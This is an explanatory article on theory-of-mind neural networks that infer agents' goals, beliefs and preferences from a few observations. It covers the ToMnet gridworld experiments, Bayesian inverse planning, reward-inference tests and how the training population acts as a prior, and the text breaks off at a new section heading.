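# Theory-of-mind networks: predicting agents from a few observations

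## What theory-of-mind networks infer, and from what

A theory-of-mind network is a neural network that learns from the behavior of many agents to predict a new agent's behavior from only a few observations. In psychology, "theory of mind" means the human ability to explain what other people do by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to them. Someone who sees a stranger sprint toward a bus stop concludes at once that the stranger wants to catch the bus and thinks it is about to leave. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced the network approach with a system called the ToMnet.

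Part of the interest in such networks comes from AI safety. An AI system that helps people has to find out what they want, and people seldom write that down completely. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) starts from computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that AI systems should begin uncertain about human preferences and learn about them from human behavior. A network that could infer preferences from a handful of actions would suit this plan well. However, many theory-of-mind networks predict behavior, and a good prediction of what someone will do may not reveal what that person wants.

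### A small gridworld

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a robot or a program. Many experiments use simulated agents in a gridworld, a board of squares on which the agent moves one step at a time. For example, an agent might start in the south-west corner of a five-by-five board, with an apple in the south-east corner and a pear in the north-west corner, each four steps away. The agent loses 1 point with every step. The apple is worth 10 points to it and the pear nothing, and eating either fruit ends the episode.

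The state is the current arrangement of the board, including the agent's position. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory is the record of states and actions from an episode. The reward function assigns points: minus 1 for a step, 10 for the apple, and 0 for the pear. The numbers represent what the agent wants, and another system could maximize the same function.

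A goal is a single outcome that the agent pursues in one episode, here eating the apple. It specifies less about the agent's preferences than a reward function does. A second agent that values the apple at 10 and the pear at 8 would also head for the apple on this board. If the pear were moved to the square beside the start, the second agent would eat the pear, while the first would still walk to the apple.

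A belief is what the agent takes to be true about the board, and it can be false. If an agent that wants the apple sees only neighboring squares, and someone swaps the two fruits out of its sight, it will still walk east, toward what is now the pear. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore treat the reward function and the field of view as properties of the agent, and only the layout and the effects of each move as properties of the environment.

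### Bayes' rule over hidden characteristics

The observer, meaning the network or person that watches the agent, sees the trajectory and has to work back to what produced it. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe theory of mind as an inference problem of this kind. A forward model runs from beliefs and desires to behavior, and an inverse model runs from behavior back to beliefs and desires. Bayes' rule gives the exact form of the inverse. With θ for the agent's hidden characteristics (its reward function, its beliefs, how carefully it plans) and τ for the trajectory, the rule is

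P(θ | τ) = P(τ | θ) × P(θ) / P(τ)

The prior, P(θ), is the probability of each kind of agent before any observation. The likelihood, P(τ | θ), is the probability that an agent of that kind would produce the observed trajectory, τ. The posterior, P(θ | τ), is the probability the observer should assign to each kind of agent after seeing the trajectory. It equals the prior times the likelihood, divided by P(τ) so that the probabilities add up to one.

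To compute the likelihood, the observer needs an account of how wants turn into actions. The standard one is the noisily rational or Boltzmann model, in which the probability of action a in state s is

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. β measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 it acts at random, and at high β it almost always picks the best action. In between, it makes mistakes, but those that lose more reward are rarer. The likelihood of a whole trajectory is the product of these probabilities over its steps.

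In the fruit world, suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that the agent values only the apple or only the pear, at 10 points in either case, and that β is 1. For an apple-seeker, a first step east has a Q-value of 6 (10 points less four steps), and a first step north has a Q-value of 4, because the detour adds two steps. The Boltzmann rule then gives the apple-seeker a 0.88 probability of stepping east, and the pear-seeker 0.12. One step east raises the probability that the agent wants the apple from 0.5 to 0.88, and a second raises it to 0.99. If agents were less careful, with β at 0.1, the first step would raise it only to 0.55, so an observer that assumes the wrong β will infer too much or too little from the agent's actions.

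### Inverse reinforcement learning and inverse planning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and learns behavior that earns a lot of reward. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir formulated the problem as Bayesian inference with a Boltzmann likelihood. They assume that the agent is trying to maximize its total reward, and so is not exploring, and that its policy stays the same over time. They explain that inferring the reward function has an advantage over copying the policy, which looks simpler, because a system that knows the reward function can compute a new policy when the environment changes.

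Cognitive scientists developed a closely related method, Bayesian inverse planning, while studying how people understand each other. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses Bayes' rule to infer which goal would lead a roughly rational planner to take the observed path. To predict the next action, the method averages over the possible goals, weighting each by its posterior probability. After one step east in the fruit world, this gives a probability of 0.70 that the agent steps east again.

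In their first experiment, 16 participants watched dots move through simple mazes and, at various pauses, rated how likely each dot was to be heading for each of three marked goals. The ratings closely matched the models' predictions, even in subtle cases. For example, when a dot went around a wall that had a gap in it, participants thought it less likely to be heading for a goal it could have reached easily through the gap.

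Both methods are slow because Q-values depend on the reward function, so the observer has to solve a new planning problem to score each hypothesis about what the agent wants. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify this repeated planning as the main computational load in each round of the search, and the load grows steeply with the size of the world. Adding ten doors that can each be open or shut would turn the fruit world's 25 positions into 25,600 states. The denominator of Bayes' rule adds more computation because it covers every reward function under consideration. Bajgar and colleagues, for example, avoid some of this work by inferring the Q-values first and deriving the rewards from them in one step, which let them work from the raw screen images of two Atari games.

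Their shortcut still relies on the Boltzmann model, and this dependence on an assumed planner is harder to fix than slowness. The simplest model that Baker and colleagues tested gives each agent one fixed goal, so it can explain a detour only as noise. Two richer versions allow the agent to change its mind or to run an errand on the way, and the version with changeable goals matched people's judgments best in the first experiment. For each version, the researchers had to specify in advance what sorts of reasons an agent might have. The assumption of rationality is also wrong as a description of people. Ho and Griffiths point to work that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began in the 1970s, which documented systematic departures from rationality. Random slips around the best action do not capture these departures.

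### Learning the inference from many agents

A theory-of-mind network learns from examples instead of relying on a hand-written planner. Its designers assemble a training population, a large set of agents that are usually simulated. In each round of training, the network receives a few episodes from one agent and predicts something about that agent in another episode. The training procedure compares the prediction with what happened and adjusts the network's weights. Over many agents, the network learns to predict new agents quickly, so researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

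Rabinowitz and colleagues relate the result to Bayes' rule. The trained weights act as a prior because they hold what the agents in the population have in common. The vector that the network computes from a new agent's record holds what sets that agent apart, and acts as a posterior. Researchers don't have to specify how agents plan, but their choice of training agents now introduces assumptions that used to be built into the planner.

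This is also a form of amortized inference. Most of the computation happens once, during training, and every later inference reuses what the network learned. *MAVRL* (2026), a paper on reward learning from several kinds of human feedback, describes the usual arrangement, in which an encoder network takes in observations and directly outputs an approximate posterior. For a new agent, the network runs once instead of searching through hypotheses again.

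Using a network to approximate exact Bayesian inference saves computation but can reduce accuracy. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) simulated agents that pay to uncover hidden payoffs in a branching tree and then choose a path through it. The observer had to infer how many steps ahead an agent plans (one, two or three) and how many uncovered payoffs it can remember (two or five). In trees five levels deep, exact Bayesian inference picked the right combination 88% of the time. A network trained to imitate the exact answers was right 46% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing.

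Theory-of-mind networks are also less transparent than inverse planning. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* that inverse planning keeps beliefs and desires as separate quantities that a researcher can inspect and change. A learned vector may mix them, and no part of it has to correspond to either.

### Next action, goal, belief and reward function

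"Inferring what an agent is up to" can refer to several different outputs. Cuzzolin (2026) argues in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* that a machine theory of mind should produce a range of them, some observable and some mental, none of which is preferred in every situation. Four of them are easy to confuse, and the table gives an example of each for the fruit world after one step east.

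| Output | Example | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | East again, probability 0.70 | The next move |
| Goal | The apple, probability 0.88 | Usually the end of the episode |
| Belief | The apple is in the south-east corner | The simulator's record of what the agent has seen |
| Reward function | Apple 10, pear 8, each step −1 | The simulator's settings, or behavior across many different boards |

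A network can learn to predict an agent's next action from any log of behavior, because the behavior itself supplies the labels. Such logs don't include labels for beliefs or reward functions. Researchers can look these up in a simulation, but Cuzzolin considers true labels for mental states unavailable in all realistic settings. Doering and colleagues conclude that without such labels, nobody can distinguish a model that infers mental states from one that has only learned patterns in behavior that correlate with them.

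The outputs also have different uses. Someone who has the reward function, the agent's beliefs and a model of its planning can compute its next action on any board, even one nobody has seen it play. But a correct forecast of the next action is not enough alone to recover the agent's rewards and beliefs. The step east fits both an agent that wants the apple and missed the swap of the fruits and one that wants the pear and saw the swap. A network that has to forecast only that step can succeed without distinguishing the two. Rabinowitz and colleagues note that the ToMnet, unlike inverse reinforcement learning, does not have to infer a reward function to make its predictions.

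### Three tests for a reward estimate

If an AI system will pursue an estimated reward function on someone's behalf, the estimate has to meet a higher standard than a forecast does. It should stay valid when the system optimizes it in new situations, separate what the agent wants from the agent's mistakes, and come with a reliable measure of its uncertainty.

Optimizing an estimated reward is a severe test of it, because the optimizer favors states where the estimate is highest, and some of those estimates are high only through error. Arora and Doshi recommend computing the best policy for the estimated reward and scoring it under the true one, rather than comparing the two reward functions number by number. Bajgar and colleagues did this in 100 random gridworlds of 64 squares, with five short demonstrations in each. On a scale where random movement scores 0 and perfect play scores 100, policies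 that optimized their own method's average reward estimate scored 71, while policies from an older method, AVRIL, scored −22. Yet AVRIL predicted the expert's actions nearly as well as the new method did. Its predictions differed from those of a slow, near-exact reference method by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.21 for the new method. Bajgar and colleagues were evaluating a rival to their own method, but they had tuned AVRIL's main setting in its favor.

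An observer must separate wants from mistakes, because if it assumes the agent is competent, it will read errors as preferences. Suppose an agent in the fruit world wants the apple but plans only two steps ahead. From its corner it cannot tell that east is better, so it may wander north, and the observer may conclude that it prefers pears. A system acting on that conclusion would fetch the wrong fruit. The β in the Boltzmann model allows for random slips, but not for the systematic errors caused by a short horizon or a poor memory. The planner that Dubey and colleagues use models both limits explicitly, which adds unknowns to infer.

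An observer's uncertainty is trustworthy if it is calibrated, meaning that its 90% ranges contain the true value 90% of the time. In the same gridworlds, the 90% ranges from Bajgar and colleagues' newer method contained the true reward of a square 90% of the time, and those from AVRIL did so 52% of the time. A system needs calibrated uncertainty to determine when to ask a question or take the safer course. Ramachandran and Amir proved that optimizing the average reward under the posterior minimizes expected loss, provided the posterior is right. When it is wrong, caution can limit the damage. AVRIL's score rose from −22 to 37 when the policy guarded against the worst tenth of the outcomes that its posterior allowed, but the newer method reached 67 with the same precaution. The experts in these gridworlds were simulated and chose their actions by the Boltzmann rule, as the inference assumed,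 but human demonstrators may not follow that rule.

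## The original ToMnet and its gridworld experiments

Rabinowitz and colleagues presented ToMnet at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018. They tested it in small gridworlds, where they controlled each agent's goals and how far it could see. Several later networks keep ToMnet's division into three modules.

### Three modules

For each prediction, the ToMnet receives recordings of an agent's past episodes, the beginning of its current episode, and a query state, which is the board at the moment the prediction concerns. The recordings show the whole board and every action, but not the agent's reward function, its policy or any identifying label.

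The character net summarizes the past episodes. It passes each episode, τ, through the same neural network, f, and adds up the results:

e_char = f(τ₁) + f(τ₂) + … + f(τ_N)

The sum is the character embedding, a vector of two or eight numbers, depending on the experiment. The sum can include any number of episodes, and their order doesn't affect it. This suits traits that stay the same from one episode to the next, such as a favorite object.

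The mental state net handles what changes within an episode, such as which parts of the board the agent has already seen. Its network, g, combines the current episode, up to the step before the query, with the character embedding:

e_mental = g(τ_current, e_char)

The prediction net takes the query state, x, and both embeddings, and estimates the probability of each action, a:

π̂(a | x, e_char, e_mental)

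It also has outputs for two longer-range predictions. One is the probability that the agent will consume each object by the end of the episode. The other is the successor representation, a map of where the agent will spend its time, in which later visits count for less. For each square, s, the map's value is

SR(s) = (1/Z) × Σₖ γᵏ × [1 if the agent is on s after k steps, otherwise 0]

Z makes the values add up to one, and the discount factor, γ, sets how much weight later positions get. The ToMnet predicts three maps, with γ at 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. At 0.5, the agent's position ten steps ahead counts about a thousandth as much as its current position, and at 0.99 it counts about nine-tenths as much.

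Training adjusts all three modules together to reduce errors in these predictions, without specifying what either embedding should contain. "Character" and "mental state" are the designers' names for what they expected each module to capture, and the separation between them comes only from which episodes each module receives.

### Inferring goals without predicting rewards

Rabinowitz and colleagues first studied agents that moved at random, then agents with goals. Each agent with goals moved on an 11-by-11 board with up to four random walls and four objects, and consuming any object ended the episode. The agents could see the whole board. They lost 0.01 points per move and 0.05 for walking into a wall. Each object was worth between 0 and 1 point, and its value differed from agent to agent. The agents planned by value iteration, a standard algorithm that computes the best action in every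 state, so they acted optimally under their own reward functions.

In one version, the ToMnet received a single complete past episode, and its predictions for a new board qualitatively matched what the agent did there. In a harder version, it received only snapshots, each showing one state and one action, from up to ten past episodes. Its predictions improved with more snapshots, but even with none it predicted sensible behavior, such as moving away from corners. When walls left an agent with only one object in reach, the ToMnet predicted that the agent would consume that object regardless of its favorite, because doing so ended the episode and stopped the loss of points.

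For the snapshot version, the researchers limited the character embedding to two numbers so that they could plot each agent as a point on a plane. The points separated according to which object each agent preferred, and agents with no snapshots sat in the middle. The ToMnet was not trained to predict rewards, and the same separation appeared when it had to predict only the next action. A network can therefore learn about an agent's preferences from training only to predict behavior.

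This is much less information than a reward function contains. The researchers drew the object values from a distribution that gives one object nearly all of the reward, so the agents differed mainly in which of four objects they liked best. The population included no agent that valued the apple at 10 and the pear at 8, for example, so representing a second choice would have done little to improve the network's predictions. The researchers could read the plot only because they knew each agent's favorite and colored the points to match. A system meant to act for the agent would still need a way to translate a position on the plane into a value for each object. A further experiment, in which a fifth of the agents received a large penalty for each move, showed that the ToMnet could also learn how agents trade distance against preference.

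### Agents trained by deep reinforcement learning

Perfect planners are easy to describe by hand, so they give a learned observer little advantage. The next agents were neural networks trained with deep reinforcement learning, and nobody had written down how they chose their actions. Each board also contained a subgoal. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the subgoal and 1 point for consuming its preferred object, but consuming any of the four objects ended the episode, so it had to visit the subgoal first to earn both.

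Rabinowitz and colleagues trained three "species" of agent:

- Blind agents could not see the board. They received only their previous action and reward, but had a memory.
- Sighted agents without memory saw a five-by-five window around themselves and reacted to whatever was in it.
- Sighted agents with memory saw the same window and could remember what they had passed.

The ToMnet learned from 120 agents, ten trained networks for each combination of species and preferred object. The researchers then tested it on 120 agents it had never observed. These came from the same three species and differed from the training agents only in the random seed of their own training. The researchers had also kept only the 20 best performers from each set of 33 networks. The test therefore measured how well the ToMnet generalized to new individuals of familiar and fairly competent kinds, not to new kinds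 of agent.

The ToMnet inferred an agent's species from past episodes, since the species was not part of its input, and adjusted its predictions to match. It predicted that blind agents would keep moving until they hit a wall and then turn, that sighted agents without memory would consume objects as they came across them, and that sighted agents with memory would search the interior for the subgoal.

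The researchers also removed modules to measure what each one contributed. The table gives the prediction errors on held-out agents, where lower is better.

| Modules present | Next action | Object consumed | Successor representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction net only | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| With mental state net | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| With character net | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| With both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

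The action error is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the action the agent took. An error of 1.12 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.33, and an error of 0.73 to 0.48, while guessing evenly among the five actions would give 0.20. Past episodes helped most in predicting which object an agent would consume, as one would expect of a stable preference. When the researchers gave the full ToMnet another agent's character embedding, its action error rose to 1.69, slightly worse than guessing. The network therefore depended heavily on the embedding, and it predicted worse with the wrong embedding than with none.

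### The information bottleneck and the wall-followers

With these more complicated agents, a two-number embedding gave poor predictions, and the researchers could find little structure in an eight-number one. They then added an information bottleneck, which makes it costly for the network to store information about an agent. The character net now outputs a bell-shaped probability distribution, q, over embeddings instead of a single point, and training adds the penalty

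β × D_KL(q(e_char) ‖ p(e_char))

Here p is a standard bell curve, the same for every agent, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q departs from it. The researchers raised the weight β gradually from 0 to 0.01. Using a dimension of the embedding lowers the total loss only if it improves the network's predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

Four of the eight dimensions fell back to the standard curve and carried no information. Of the other four, two separated the species and two the preferred objects. For blind agents, the two preference dimensions also stayed at the standard curve, because an agent that cannot see objects does not reveal which one it likes. An observer without evidence should behave this way, but the experiment did not check whether the width of the distributions was calibrated in less extreme cases.

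The embedding also divided the sighted agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about. They compared the ToMnet's predictions for an agent at the center of each group and found that one group explored the board clockwise and the other counterclockwise. These are the two classic ways to get through a maze without memory, by keeping either the right or the left hand on the wall. Some agents had learned one rule through reinforcement learning, and the rest had learned the other. A method that scores a fixed list of hypotheses would have found this difference only if the list included it. The groups describe how the agents search, so agents in different groups could still want the same object.

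### Predicting actions based on false beliefs

Psychologists often test for theory of mind with the Sally-Anne task. Sally puts a toy somewhere and leaves, and Anne then moves it. A child who understands that beliefs can be false predicts that Sally will look where she left the toy. Infants and apes cannot explain their answer, so researchers infer where they expect the character to go, for instance from their eye movements.

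Rabinowitz and colleagues built a gridworld equivalent of the Sally-Anne test. Each time an agent stepped on the subgoal, the four objects had a 0.1 probability of instantly trading places. If this happened outside the agent's field of view, the agent received the same input as if nothing had moved, so its next action stayed the same even though its picture of the board was outdated. The agents had encountered such swaps during training, and they corrected their course once they saw that an object had gone.

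In the hand-built test, an agent with a five-by-five window saw its favorite object, walked away to the subgoal, and then had to decide whether to turn back. If the objects swapped within two squares of the agent, it could see the change, and its probability of turning back fell sharply. If the swap happened farther away, the probability did not change. The ToMnet saw every swap, but it still predicted that only swaps within the agent's view would make the agent less likely to turn back.

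The researchers then looked at swaps on randomly generated boards. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, to measure how much a swap changed an agent's behavior. The agents' next actions changed only when the swap was in view. The ToMnet's predictions also changed less for more distant swaps, but the effect faded gradually instead of stopping at the edge of the agent's view, so the predictions somewhat overestimated the effect of distant swaps. When the population included agents with windows from three to nine squares wide, the ToMnet inferred from past behavior how far each agent could see and adjusted its predictions.

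The results were qualitatively the same when the ToMnet had never seen a swap in training. Rabinowitz and colleagues concluded that a network can implicitly learn about false beliefs just by watching competent agents that see only part of their world, and they did not credit any special feature of the architecture.

How much this demonstrates is disputed. In *Mind the Gap*, Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) warn that a network can pass simulated false-belief tests through shortcuts, such as rules about positions and distances, without representing what anyone believes. They say they have not shown that any particular system did this. For the ToMnet, one such rule would be that an agent returns to where its favorite object was earlier, unless that square is now close to the agent. If the cutoff for "close" were set separately for each agent, this rule would also fit the results for agents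 with different windows.

Cuzzolin and Nikita Krasnytskyi make a stronger claim in a paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). They built an open-source variant called ToMnet-N, which leaves out the module for past trajectories, and it too predicted trajectories accurately in a false-belief test. They attribute this to pattern recognition, helped by false-belief scenarios that made up about 10% of the training material. Their short paper includes no experiment that separates pattern recognition from inference about beliefs. The original ToMnet succeeded without any swaps in training, which also counts against the idea that it needed targeted practice, though it does not rule out a distance rule.

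Whichever explanation is right, the ToMnet can predict that an agent that did not see a swap will walk to where its favorite object used to be. But none of the network's outputs would indicate to another system that the walk was a mistake.

### Reported beliefs and where their labels come from

To make beliefs explicit, Rabinowitz and colleagues gave the ToMnet another output, a belief head that estimates where the agent thinks each object is. For each object, it produces a probability distribution over the 121 squares and the possibility that the object is absent.

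Records of behavior include no labels for this output, and actions are a poor substitute because an agent walking toward the apple reveals little about where it thinks the pear is. The researchers therefore added a similar head to the agents and trained the agents to report the location of every object at each step. The ToMnet then learned to predict these reports from the agents' movements. It captured the main differences between agents, including the tendency of agents with narrower windows to report outdated locations more often.

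The agents' belief reports did not cause their actions. In each agent, the belief head and the policy both read from the same internal memory, but the policy never received the belief head's output, so deleting the head from a trained agent would not change how it acted. The labels therefore record what the belief head reported, which may differ from the information that guided the agent's movements. To excuse an action as a mistake, a system has to know what information the agent acted on.

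Rabinowitz and colleagues doubted that this method would scale, because real people do not continuously report their beliefs, and nobody can predict beliefs about every aspect of the world. They suggested that an observer might learn from its own mental states instead, though these data could be biased and noisy.

Bianco, Rigato and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation*. Their observer is an adapted ToMnet that sees up to five past steps of a single episode. Its belief labels come from its own control system, which plans using an explicit probability for each possible target location, so the labeled beliefs do influence action. The researchers tested how often observers with and without a belief head identified an actor's target among four identical objects. Over all test cases, the belief head raised accuracy by at most 1.9 percentage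 points. The gain was larger when the actor could not yet see its target. In those cases, after training on 15 maps, accuracy was 58% with the belief head and 51% without it, compared with 25% for guessing. The method assumes that other agents form beliefs much as the observer does. It still helped with actors whose abilities differed from the observer's, but accuracy fell slightly as the difference grew.

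### Trait-ToM and fast weights

In the ToMnet, the character embedding is one more input to a prediction net whose weights are the same for every agent. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution*, replaced this arrangement in a system called Trait-ToM. A second network, known as a hypernetwork, reads the character embedding, here an average over past episodes, and outputs the weights for two layers of the prediction net:

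h = σ(W₁ f(s, e_mental) + b₁)

e_pred = W₂ h + b₂

The function f extracts features from the current state, s, and the mental state embedding, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂ are "fast weights", which the hypernetwork computes for each agent, whereas ordinary weights stay fixed after training, so an agent's traits can change how the network uses the current state. For example, the fast weights for a short-sighted agent could reduce the influence of distant objects.

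The researchers compared Trait-ToM with a ToMnet of about the same size in a world of colored keys and doors. The 32 types of actor combined four preferred colors, four fields of view and two ways of searching. Some actors wandered at random, and others guessed where an object was and went to check. During training, the observers received each actor's current intention (to find, go to or pick up something) and labels for its preferred color.

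When training mixed all 32 types, Trait-ToM identified the intentions of the guess-and-check actors 82% of the time, against 76% for the ToMnet. They predicted next actions about equally well, at 61% and 60%. Both networks did much worse when trained on one type at a time, without returning to earlier types. When the random wanderers came first in the sequence, accuracy on their intentions fell from 91% to 47% for Trait-ToM and from 88% to 37% for the ToMnet. Fast weights reduced but did not remove the dependence on a well-mixed training population.

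On a false-belief test in which two doors swapped places, Trait-ToM's advantage over the ToMnet was statistically significant but small. For actors with the narrowest view, the predicted effect of the swap correlated with the true effect at 0.936 for Trait-ToM and 0.929 for the ToMnet.

Nguyen and colleagues also let an assistant act on the predictions. The assistant saw the whole board, while the actor it was helping was wrong about where its door was. A simple version predicted the actor's goal and next action, computed the best action for that goal, and intervened only if the predicted action differed from the best one. Another version used reinforcement learning to learn when to intervene, and did better. This learned assistant brought actors to their doors more often and sooner, with fewer interventions, when it used Trait-ToM's predictions than when it used the ToMnet's. This is closer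 to acting on someone's behalf than anything in the original experiments, because the assistant had to pursue the actor's goal while correcting the actor's mistake. But the goal was one of four colors that the observer had learned from labels, and the actors obeyed every instruction.

### Limits and later extensions

Rabinowitz and colleagues described their experiments as simple illustrations. All took place in gridworlds, with the whole board visible to the observer. The agents varied in only a few respects, and the researchers suggested adding others, such as whether an agent is helpful or hostile. The ToMnet also only predicted agents' behavior and never had to use its predictions in a task. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) adds its need for large amounts of data as a limitation. For the goal-directed and deep reinforcement learning agents, training ran for two million batches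 of 16 examples, or 32 million examples in total.

*Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), from the group that developed Trait-ToM, drops the assumption that the observer sees everything. Its world has several rooms, and the observer sees only the one the actor is in. The ToMnet loses detail by compressing each agent's history into one vector, so the group's system, ToMMY, stores the individual steps and looks up those that resemble the current situation. In the hardest test, an actor passed a room with keys, crossed a room of distractions, and reached a box whose color showed which key it needed. The keys might have switched places by the time it returned. ToMMY predicted the actor's subsequent movements more accurately than the ToMnet did. The observers learned to predict pickups, which were rare, only if the researchers rebalanced the training data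 to include more of them.

Other researchers have built ToMnets into agents that perform tasks. In *ToMCAT* (2025), cooperating agents use one to predict their teammates' behavior. Given one past episode, its accuracy in predicting a teammate's next action stopped improving after about 40 steps of that episode and 10 steps of the current one. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses the cooperative cooking game Overcooked and describes a network that outputs the probability of each intention on a fixed list, such as picking up an onion. The game supplies the correct labels during training. These probabilities are easier to interpret than a character embedding, but such a network cannot output an intention that isn't on its list.

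## How the training population acts as a prior

A training population limits what an observer can infer, much as a fixed list of intentions does, but its effect is harder to see. Designers choose which agents to simulate and how many of each kind, and these choices set the prior probabilities that the network applies to every agent it later observes. In a few simple cases, the size of this effect can be calculated exactly.

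### From average error to Bayes' rule

Suppose designers draw each training agent's hidden characteristics, θ, from a distribution P(θ), let the agent act, and train a network to predict its actions. Across the whole of training, a behavior record τ turns up with probability

ξ(τ) = Σ_θ P(θ) × P(τ | θ)

The usual training loss is the logarithmic error introduced earlier for the ToMnet's action predictions. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, explain that a network π exceeds the lowest possible average loss by exactly D_KL(ξ ‖ π), which is zero only if π matches ξ. A network that matches ξ must predict the next action, a, as follows:

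P(a | τ) = Σ_θ P(θ | τ) × P(a | θ, τ)

The forecast with the lowest average loss on the training population is the Bayesian forecast whose prior is P(θ), the distribution of θ in that population. The network approaches this forecast during training, although nobody programs Bayes' rule into it or gives it any agent's θ.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, illustrated this with a small network that predicted tosses of coins with unknown biases. The exact predictor needs only a running count of heads and tails, and the trained network's memory states formed a pattern that closely resembled those counts. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, found that meta-trained agents closely matched Bayes-optimal behavior in several prediction and decision tasks. This result requires that some setting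 of the network's weights represent the Bayesian solution and that training find it. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) calls these conditions realizability and convergence. Real networks meet them only approximately.

### Agents that ignore the board

The simplest agents that Rabinowitz and colleagues studied paid no attention to their surroundings. Each had a fixed probability for each of five actions: up, down, left, right and stay. The researchers drew these probabilities, p, from a Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to

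p₁^(α−1) × p₂^(α−1) × … × p₅^(α−1)

The number α sets how varied an agent's behavior is. At α = 0.01, most agents perform one action almost all the time, though which action differs from agent to agent, while at α = 3 most agents mix all five actions. The researchers treated agents with the same α as a species and trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 agents from each species, showing the network between zero and ten past actions of each agent.

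The exact prediction is easy to derive. If an agent has taken n actions, of which n_a were action a, the likelihood of the record is the product of the terms p_a^(n_a). Multiplying this by the prior gives another Dirichlet distribution, with n_a + α in place of α for each action. The mean of that distribution is the forecast:

P(next action is a) = (n_a + α) / (n + 5α)

In effect, the prior adds α imaginary observations of each action to the real ones. Suppose the observer sees an agent move left once. With α = 0.01, the probability that it moves left next time is 1.01/1.05, or 0.96. With α = 3, it is 4/16, or 0.25, barely above the initial 0.20. After five moves to the left in a row, the two probabilities are 0.99 and 0.40. The trained ToMnets approximated these exact answers, and their character embeddings arranged agents by how often they had taken each action, which is the only information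 about an agent that the formula uses.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested each ToMnet on other species and found that it best predicted the species it was trained on. The table gives the average errors that the formula implies after one sighting, again on the logarithmic scale.

| Observer's training population | Error on agents with α = 0.01 | Error on agents with α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.01 | 0.21 | 3.50 |
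| α = 3 | 1.40 | 1.60 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 0.57 | 1.86 |
| None (guesses evenly) | 1.61 | 1.61 |

An observer trained on agents that almost always repeat the same action does far worse than guessing when it is tested on agents that vary their actions. It gives each action it hasn't seen the agent take a probability below 0.01, yet the agent takes one of those actions three-quarters of the time. The opposite mismatch hurts predictions less, because an observer trained on varied agents never gives any action a probability near zero.

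The researchers also trained a ToMnet on both species together. It learned to expect agents of either kind and adjusted its predictions accordingly. In the exact version, with equal numbers of each, a first move to the left is equally likely from either species, so the observer gives a second one a probability of 0.61, the average of 0.96 for the rigid species and 0.25 for the other. If the agent moves left again, the probability that it belongs to the rigid species rises from 0.50 to 0.79, and if it does something else, that probability falls to 0.05. Training on the mixed population prevents the worst errors but makes the observer somewhat less accurate on each species than training on that species alone.

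### Agents with a high cost of moving

For agents with goals, the population also affects what an observer infers about their preferences. In one ToMnet experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues gave 20% of the agents a large penalty of 0.5 points per move, so these agents generally went for the closest object instead of their favorite. If an agent had taken a long path to an object, the ToMnet predicted that it would seek the same object again from any starting point. If the agent had taken the closest object, the predictions were less certain, and the ToMnet tended to predict that the agent would again take whatever was near.

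A simplified version shows how much this depends on the 20%. Assume that high-cost agents always take the nearest object, that the others always take their favorite, and that the favorite is equally likely to be any of the four. A high-cost agent then takes the nearest object with probability 1 and an ordinary agent with probability 1/4. If s is the share of high-cost agents in the population, one nearest-object choice gives

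P(high cost | took nearest) = s / (s + (1 − s)/4)

At s = 0.2 this is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.2), or 0.50. The choice is also evidence of what the agent likes, but only if the agent is ordinary. A high-cost agent has a favorite too, but the object it ate is no more likely than the others to be that favorite. At s = 0.2, the probability that the agent ate its favorite is therefore 0.50 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.25, or about 0.63.

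| High-cost share of the population | Probability that this agent is high-cost | Probability that it ate its favorite |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 |

If an assistant could carry any object to the agent, distance would no longer matter. After seeing the agent make a single choice, an assistant trained on the first population would fetch the same object again and expect to be right 94% of the time. An assistant trained on the third population, having seen the same choice, would expect to be wrong more often than right and might do better to ask.

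Further episodes can correct a bad estimate of s. If the agent takes the nearest object on a second board, and that object is different from the one it took on the first, it must be a high-cost agent. Observers trained on any of the three populations will classify it as one and can then predict all of its choices perfectly. But their probability for each object being its favorite returns to 0.25, because none of its choices depended on its favorite.

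### A population stated as parameters

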